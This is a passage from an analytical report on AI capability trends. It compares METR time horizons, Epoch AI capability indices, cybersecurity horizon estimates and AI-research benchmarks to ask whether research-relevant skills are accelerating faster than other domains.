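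METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope for benchmarks that publish results for individual tasks, or separately for easy, medium and hard ones. Other benchmarks publish only a total score, which is not enough to determine both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

This assumption affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes, guessing doesn't help, and the best score rises from 40% to 90% in a year. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon goes from about 6 minutes to 126, which is 4.3 doublings, or one every 2.8 months. With a slope of 1.2, the same scores give a horizon that goes from 8 minutes to 36, doubling every 5.5 months.

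METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope well above 0.6. When METR ignored the detailed results and used only total scores, its estimate of the horizon grew too fast. The shortcut worked better on METR's own suite, where it usually came within 25% of the original estimates, but the assumed slope came from that suite.

The human times were often rough too. For LiveCodeBench, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar problems took him while preparing for job interviews. For MATH, a set of contest problems, he timed himself and got 24 of 28 right. For OSWorld, which tests computer use through screenshots, METR took the lengths of the benchmark's recorded human demonstrations and divided them by 0.72, the human success rate, to allow for failed attempts. It did not adjust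 the times in its own suite this way, which may make software horizons look somewhat short by comparison.

METR used a different method for driving, counting an hour in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving system did not disengage as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant average rate of one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% at t = 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a time horizon of 69 minutes. The data came from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps.

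### Why METR set video aside

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25).

Video understanding failed this test. On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far beyond the longest video in the set.

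METR had used a video's length as the time a person would need to answer a question about it, but people can skip to the relevant part. In the discussion of a preliminary version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, one commenter guessed that a practised person would need only 5 to 10 minutes for a question about an hour-long video. METR then checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship between length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero.

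Pay was also a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though the jobs require skills similar to those in METR's own tasks.

### Results

The table gives the main results, which apply to models available by about mid-2025.

| Domain | Main benchmarks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
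|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning | Similar to software and reasoning |
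| Driving | Tesla disengagement data | Roughly similar to software in the preliminary version | About 20 months |

AI time horizons on METR's software and research suite were near the middle of the domains compared. Time horizons were growing faster in contest mathematics and were of similar length on science questions. Research-relevant capabilities therefore did not stand out from other intellectual work with definite answers, in either the length of their time horizons or the rate of growth. Their time horizons were much longer than those for computer use, but were not clearly growing faster.

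METR found that progress in every domain was consistent with exponential growth or slightly faster. The study cannot show which domain sped up first, because it did not date changes in growth rate and compare them across domains. Much of the data also comes from before AI companies handed a large share of their own coding to AI, so the results are more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a test of whether AI is speeding up AI research.

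Computer use lagged partly because models often clicked in the wrong place. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found this error in more than 75% of them. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so misplaced clicks may not fully explain the lag.

A rough calculation supports the size of the gap. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people took a median of 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and succeeded on about 73% of them, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. If every task took the median time, METR's method would give a horizon of about 1.6 minutes, roughly one-sixtieth of the 100 minutes for software.

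The growth rates are less certain. In the preliminary version, AI had improved about 50-fold at contest mathematics in one year, and Tesla's system sixfold in three. These figures imply doubling times of about 2 and 14 months, compared with 3 and 20 in the final study. The two versions may not cover exactly the same periods, and METR had also obtained results for individual mathematics questions in the meantime. Mathematics still had the shorter doubling time after the revision, but the order of two domains with similar doubling times might have changed.

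Tesla's figures also do not represent the best self-driving technology. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon.

### How a gap can stay constant

Two domains can improve at the same rate without the weaker one catching up. Suppose the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 2 minutes, and both double every four months. The 50-fold gap equals about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50), so computer use is about 23 months behind. The delay would be about 21 months with a 40-fold gap and 27 months with a 100-fold gap.

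After a year, both horizons have doubled three times, to 800 minutes for software and 16 minutes for computer use. Software's lead has grown from 98 to 784 minutes, but its horizon is still 50 times as long, and computer use is still 23 months behind. Someone who looked only at the difference in minutes would think software was pulling away, while someone who looked only at the eightfold gain in computer use might think it was catching up.

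Computer use would catch up with software only if its time horizon doubled more often. If its doubling time fell to three months while software's stayed at four, it would gain one doubling a year on software and close the gap in about five and a half years. If software's doubling time fell to three months instead, the ratio between the two horizons would grow from 50 to 100 within a year, which is the pattern to expect if only research-relevant capabilities are accelerating.

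The delay in months can also shrink without the lagging domain catching up. If time horizons in both domains started doubling every three months, the ratio between them would remain 50, but the delay would fall from 23 months to 17.

These calculations treat every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step, which Fithian found is not the case for software. The computer-use horizon in 2025 was near the lower end of the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer software tasks are barely harder than shorter ones, so it might grow quickly for a while even if models don't improve any faster.

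### Newer software measurements

METR revised its software scale in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, although this trend reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

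On the new tasks, the same two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the tasks within one domain thus altered the measured growth rate by a fifth, so a difference of that size between two domains, measured on unrelated sets of tasks, is weak evidence that one is improving faster.

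The new suite soon became too easy. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

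After METR added longer tasks in November, the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached a time horizon of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays this result from reporting by The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour week, the new horizon is 24 times the one in the 2025 comparison, which was about 100 minutes. If the computer-use horizon were still 50 times shorter, it would now be about 48 minutes.

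*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons for WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. A single curve fitted the data from June 2023 to February 2026 well, which gives no obvious sign of a separate acceleration in machine-learning skill. However, a language model estimated how long the tasks would take a typical AI researcher working without AI help, so the horizon lengths are not comparable with METR's.

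### Cybersecurity

The most detailed time horizon estimates outside METR's own suite are for cybersecurity. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks, with tasks estimated to take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the doubling time was about five months. Each model had only one attempt at each task, which Peters acknowledged as a limitation in *extending cyber task horizons*.

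Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, conducted a larger study with ten professional security experts. It found that the time horizon for offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had horizons of about three hours. Clark noted in *Import AI 452* that both models were above the two trend lines.

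An increase from 6 minutes to about three hours is five doublings. If the two studies had used the same scale, the horizon would have doubled roughly every seven weeks between June 2025 and February 2026, much faster than either study's own trend. Some of the increase must therefore come from differences between the studies in tasks, human completion times or test conditions.

One of those conditions is how much text a model may process and produce, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Some of that rise may reflect the second attempt rather than the bigger budget. Even so, 10.5 hours is close to the roughly 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 on software, so the apparent gap between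 cybersecurity and software is sensitive to the budget.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate set of tasks and reports the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

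Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and none took more than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a similar jump on about fifteen other benchmarks, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

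The following table compares growth in the two fields. AISI calculated the 80% figure for software from METR's data.

| Source | Domain | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| AISI | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus | Cybersecurity | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
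| The Decoder on Lyptus | Cybersecurity | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

Time horizons in both software and cybersecurity have grown faster recently than over the whole period. Whether software is improving faster than cybersecurity depends on the estimates used. METR's and Lyptus's estimates since 2024 suggest that software is improving about twice as fast, while AISI's two estimates are almost equal. AISI's estimates are better matched in success rate and period, and they give little support to the claim that software, and with it AI research, is improving faster. A new training method could also explain similar growth in the two fields, since work in both is easy to check.

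Several figures from 2025 are now out of date. The time horizon for software has grown from about 100 minutes to about a week, and the horizon for cybersecurity from 6 minutes to hours. A seven-month doubling time still fits the software trend since 2019, but not the current pace. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time for cybersecurity is also out of date. The 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use is based on scores from March 2025, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

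### How much the comparison can bear

In a note METR published on the method's limits, Kwa put the usual error in a model's time horizon at a factor of about two in either direction. An error of that size could reverse the order of mathematics, science questions and software, but it is far too small to explain a 50-fold gap between software and computer use.

Growth rates are less sensitive to errors in human times, unless those errors grow with task length. In its January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler added that if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, their recorded times would be too short for those tasks. METR's data did not allow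 a test of this.

*BRIDGE* (2026) infers how hard tasks are from AI models' results, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This could extend the scale to many more benchmarks without timing people on each one. But using it to compare domains risks assuming the answer. Two-minute computer tasks were unusually hard for AI in 2025, so a conversion based on software tasks could greatly overestimate how long they take people, and the gap between the domains would shrink or vanish.

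The choice of benchmarks probably makes growth look more uniform than it is. Designers tend to build tests that models cannot yet pass but may pass within a year or two, and METR acknowledged that this could favour domains where progress was about to happen. A field where AI was stuck might have no benchmark. The study left out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the only domain with a short horizon, so METR could not say whether weak domains generally catch up, keep pace or stagnate.

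Benchmarks may also overstate AI's ability within a single domain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The extrapolation converts ECI scores into METR's hours, which may account for part of the discrepancy. But if the ratios are roughly right, the gap between benchmark tasks and real research work is nearly as large as the one METR found between software and computer use.

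## Epoch AI's indices: when progress sped up, and in which domains

METR's comparison covered several domains but did not identify when progress in any of them changed pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures of AI ability. It found that progress sped up on three of them at about the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which tests machine-learning work.

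### Four measures and eight curves

The first two measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the other two for the study. One combines results on individual questions from several mathematics tests, ranging from competition problems to FrontierMath, which includes research-level problems. The other is based on WeirdML, a test in which models have to write working machine-learning code.

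The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another could bend once if the data justified it, and a third gave reasoning models and other models separate straight lines, which could differ in height and slope. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

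A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a simple one, so the study judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured how far the curve missed the results of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main conclusions were the same under all four ways the study prepared the data, including one that drew a line between successive record scores so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress.

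| Measure | What it covers | First forecast used data up to | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many kinds of benchmark | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Machine-learning code written under tight limits | January 2025 | No |

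For the three measures that sped up, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On any one measure, however, several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence that it did so suddenly.

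The mathematics index is the most useful of the three for judging which capabilities sped up first. METR's measure consists largely of research-relevant work, whereas competition mathematics contributes little to the practical work of building AI. If only research-relevant capabilities had sped up, the mathematics index should have continued on its earlier trend. Instead, progress on both measures follows the same division between reasoning models and other models.

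The two domains' rates are harder to compare. The researchers set the mathematics index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, as in the ECI. Both indices therefore rise by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, no matter how quickly mathematics improved. The mathematics curve's shape can still show when progress sped up or slowed down, but its average slope doesn't measure how fast mathematics improved.

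Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may not be general. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. The study had no separate measure of law, driving or computer use, because few benchmarks have results for models from a long enough period. It therefore shows that some other abilities sped up along with research-relevant ones, but not how many.

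### The exception in machine-learning code

On WeirdML, a single straight line made the best predictions. This is some evidence against research-relevant capabilities accelerating first, because WeirdML tests writing machine-learning code, which is much closer to building AI than solving competition problems is. A feedback loop that mainly improved research skills should have shown up early on this benchmark.

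Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that WeirdML is an unusually restrictive test. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If this is correct, the gains elsewhere came largely from training in particular ways of working, and carried over only weakly to a closely related task. That would make a new training method or deliberate targeting a more likely cause of the 2024 acceleration. It would also mean that the acceleration in "research-relevant capabilities" included coding with tools but not machine-learning work without them.

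The second explanation is that the data are too limited to show a break. WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. Suppose four record-setting models, evenly spread over that year, scatter by about 3 points around their true trend on a scale like the ECI's. The standard error of the estimated slope is then about 4 points a year. A real doubling of the pace from 7 points a year to 14 would be less than two standard errors, so the test could easily miss it. The study's first WeirdML forecast also used data up to January 2025, months after reasoning models became available. If this explanation is right, the exception is not evidence for or against research capabilities accelerating first.

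A third possibility is that changes in the tests created the 2024 speed-up, as Gregory Lewis suspected in *General capability*. The other three measures each combine several sets of tests, but WeirdML is one benchmark with one format, so a speed-up caused by changing tests should not appear there. A single benchmark with a short history cannot establish this either, but WeirdML's exception casts some doubt on the other three results as well as on the idea that research capabilities accelerate first.

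The time-horizon version of WeirdML also showed no obvious break, but this adds little support. Both analyses use the same benchmark, so any peculiarity of the test would affect both. Results from another machine-learning benchmark unchanged since 2023 would be more informative.

### Dating the change

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already tried to date the change in the ECI. It covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, the analysis fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The errors were smallest for 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record score rose by 8.3 points a year; afterwards, it rose by 15.5 points a year, or 1.85 times as fast. At roughly 5 points per doubling of time horizon, that is a change from a doubling every seven months to one every four.

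The date of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for its size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When the researchers resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 90% of the samples by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one. Epoch AI also urges caution about scores from before 2023, which are based on few benchmarks. The researchers did not compare the two lines with smooth exponential growth, and the April 2026 study later found that smooth curves could predict nearly as well.

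The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. That is six months after the estimated date of the ECI's break, but the interval for the ECI's break alone is 17 months long, so the dates don't show whether progress on software and research tasks sped up before or after AI progress in general. If a narrow feedback loop were driving the acceleration, progress on those tasks would be expected to speed up first.

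OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the 90% interval for the ECI's break had ended. If the interval is right, reasoning models came too late to have started the acceleration.

The requirement that the two lines meet may explain this. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores as well as a steeper trend, the best-fitting pair of connected lines will bend before the jump so that they can reach the higher scores after it. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Record scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already about 4.7 points above the other one. The gap between the slopes is 7.8 points a year before rounding,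 so the lines, extended backwards, cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A method that doesn't allow for the jump would therefore tend to date the break too early.

One data point may have had the same effect. The older dataset gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024. The newer one lists two versions, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September. If the older analysis gave the May release the later version's score, it counted some of the year's progress four months too early.

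Reasoning models may still not account for the whole change. In the newer data, the record score for non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the next 12 months, up to GPT-4.5. Their trend of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score could be wrong by 4 or 5 points, so the flat year may be partly an error. If it was real, non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024, and something other than long chains of reasoning must have helped them.

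Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clear-cut. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power to answer each question, and released models that reason in writing, so the indices cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Could AI research by AI have caused it?

Coding agents cannot have caused the acceleration of 2024, whether it began in April or September. These agents, which can edit files, run programs and correct their own errors, were not widely used in AI research until they spread through AI companies from 2025 onwards. The models released in 2024 had also been in development for some time before their release.

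Given this timing, the clearest acceleration in the record is not evidence of recursive self-improvement. Even if better data showed that coding sped up before law in 2024, AI agents doing research could not have been the reason.

AI was already helping in a loose sense in 2024, by completing lines of code or writing training examples, but nothing in these data suggests that the help was large enough to nearly double the pace of progress.

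Whether progress sped up again after 2024 is more open to dispute. The general index showed no second acceleration up to the middle of 2026. It rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year, even though AI companies were handing more and more of their coding to AI during the second period.

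But a steady pace may need explaining, since the gains from a new training method should fade. If the boost from reasoning training was fading in 2026 while AI's help with research was growing, the two together could have kept progress steady. On this view, the timing argument is correct about what started the acceleration but does not settle what has kept it going. This is the best reply to the argument, but the general index can neither refute nor support it, because more chips and more graded training tasks could also have kept the pace steady. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from inside AI companies about how much work AI saves.

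The latest scores lend the reply some support. In *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to models up to June put the expected score for mid-November at 168, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the central trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but stress that the score is only one data point.

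There are good reasons for that restraint. In mid-August the record was still 162.5, about 2 points below the trend, so some of the autumn's rise may have been delayed progress. Scores also shift as new results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, but by 11 November it was 169. That 3-point change is half the distance between Fable 5.2 and the trend. The index had also just adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, though the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

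If the next few models also score well above the old trend line, the trend will have broken a second time, late enough that coding agents could be a cause. A general score would still not show whether research-relevant capabilities had sped up first.

### How closely domains move together

Whether a general index can stand in for separate domains depends on how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI measured this agreement with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

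The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model that does well on one benchmark thus tends to do well on others, and this tendency is only slightly stronger within a category than across categories.

These figures probably exaggerate the agreement, because many benchmarks have few results, spread over many years. METR's measurements, for example, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. If five new models all beat five old ones on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks rank the models within each group in unrelated orders, the expected correlation across all ten is still 0.76, higher than the median that Epoch AI found.

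Comparisons limited to recent models can therefore lead to different conclusions than comparisons across several years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the example of METR's time horizon and FrontierMath, which correlate highly over the years even though current models differ on them.

High rank correlations between domains show that better models tend to be better all round, but they are almost no evidence of the order in which domains sped up. If each new model gained 1 point in law, while the gains in coding grew from 1 point to 2, then 4, then 8, both tests would put the models in the same order. The rank correlation would be 1, even though only coding had accelerated.

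Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation in scores, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and weighted every major benchmark positively, so it measures general ability.

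The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it tended to do relatively well at computer use, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and low-scoring models at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". It does not separate AI research skills from other skills, because computer use falls at the same end as the models best known for coding.

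The essay suggests two reasons why one general component might dominate. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together only because developers pay to improve each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

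The two worlds have different implications for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. If ability is deep, the loop should make AI better at law and computer use soon after coding, so its research ability will have little chance to get far ahead. If ability is contingent, companies choose which abilities to pay for, and research ability can accelerate alone for as long as they favour it. According to the essay, benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

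### What the software and mathematics indices can show

Epoch AI's separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity cannot be used to compare long-run trends because of how they treat difficulty. Epoch AI explains that the software and mathematics indices take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' abilities, using results from the chosen field.

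Suppose, for example, that AI is improving at software twice as fast as at anything else, and a new software benchmark appears on which models with a general score of 150 solve half the tasks. The general index gives this benchmark a difficulty of about 150, no matter how much harder it is than the previous software benchmark. A model that is typical of its generation then gets a software score of about 150 as well. The same happens with the next benchmark, at 160, so the software index rises at the same rate as the general one and doesn't show that software progress was twice as fast.

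The indices still show how a model compares with others of similar general ability, so they can reveal the strengths of one company's models. For example, a model with a software score of 167 and a general score of 164 does as well on software tests as a typical model with a general score of 167.

Claude's lead in software is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general score in software and below it in mathematics. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

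OpenAI's models have had a different profile. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score than Astra (164 against 166) but a higher software score (167). At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Astra's mathematics score was about five months ahead of its software score, which was about two and a half months behind Fable's.

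Two of the leading companies thus had the highest scores in different fields at the same time. If a narrow feedback loop were the main influence on their models, one might expect both to stand out in software. A simpler explanation is that the companies trained their models for different things. However, the same relative scale limits this evidence. If every company had shifted effort towards software at once, software benchmarks would have looked easier, and no model would have stood out.

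The general index includes almost no security tests, so Epoch AI added 34 security benchmarks and re-estimated all the difficulties before calculating scores for the cybersecurity index. This index is useful for comparing groups of models within the field. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about as high in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index cannot be used to compare long-run trends either.

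### Attempts at separate trends

One way around the problem is to estimate several abilities for each model from the start. In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI from one ability to four. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, so it can draw mainly on one ability or on a mixture, and a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than a one-ability version did.

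The researchers derived four abilities from the data and named them afterwards: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps) and older question-answering. The trend in agentic work appeared to accelerate with the latest releases, and the researchers saw no sign of a slowdown in abstract puzzle-solving or scientific knowledge. They left question-answering out of their forecasts because no frontier model had recent results on the tests that define it.

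The tests that define this agentic ability include both software repair and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Because the method puts coding and ordinary professional work on the same axis, it can't show which of them sped up, or whether both did. The pattern fits what a research-first account predicts, but it would also fit an acceleration in long tasks of every kind.

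The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a result, and without extra information, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that expert humans are at least as good as average ones at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second assumption ties expected improvement to the time between releases, which is reasonable for filling gaps in the data but makes the result less suitable for detecting a change of pace. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic axis, although the results for frontier models were the same.

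Another approach is to group benchmarks by which models do well on them, rather than by their content. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* did this with Epoch AI's data, starting from 577 models and 50 benchmarks. Such groupings could help decide what counts as a domain, since tests with different names may measure nearly the same thing, but they do not show trends over time.

All these attempts lack a set of tests in different fields that stays the same while models improve. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, might eventually supply one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields. These include recursive self-improvement, software engineering and cybersecurity as well as law, finance and biology, so the benchmark covers both research-relevant work and comparison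 domains. GDPx is too new to show when progress in any field sped up. Its designers also chose fields where they expect frontier AI to have the most impact and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate, so it could miss the domains that lag furthest behind.

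## Tests of AI research work itself

A general index cannot show whether AI is improving at the same pace in every part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides this research into implementation and research taste. Implementation means writing and debugging code and running experiments. Research taste means deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Models already score close to the maximum on several tests of implementation. Tests of research taste are newer, and their results conflict.

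### Coding, reproduction and engineering

The best-known tests of implementation differ in how much help the AI gets and whether there is a human result for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | The software's own tests |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published study from its code and data | The published results |
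| PaperBench | Replicate an AI paper from scratch | Human attempts |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site | Human leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven machine-learning engineering problems | Human experts under time limits |

SWE-bench tests the most basic step of AI research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models saturated the benchmark in two years. Jack Clark cites a score of 93.9%, which is probably close to the maximum because benchmarks often contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions.

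Reproducing results followed a similar course. On CORE-Bench, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. SWE-bench took longer, but because models started at about 20% on CORE-Bench, the difference does not show that reproduction improved faster than coding. CORE-Bench also supplies the original researchers' code. PaperBench is harder because, according to *SEAR* (2026), agents have to replicate the whole paper without that code.

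Debugging is harder to test when nobody knows where the fault is. The closest thing to a record of such work comes from Anthropic's own engineers. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of their most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. But another Claude model determines which sessions count as successes, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

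MLE-bench and RE-Bench test whether an agent can improve a system when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. RE-Bench's seven problems are also the research problems in METR's original time-horizon suite, so progress on them already counts towards METR's software trend.

Whether agents or people do better on such tasks depends on the budget. In July 2026, METR (2026) noted that agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones on both RE-Bench, from 2024, and PaperBench, from 2025. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them, while people keep making progress. A benchmark that compares the two only after eight hours could therefore put either one ahead, depending on whether people have overtaken agents by then. Most benchmarks of this kind have one human result or none.

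These tests also cover only part of AI development. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) divides the work of building an AI system into six layers and does not rate RE-Bench as covering all of them fully, though it does credit RE-Bench with letting agents make real design choices and build core components themselves.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

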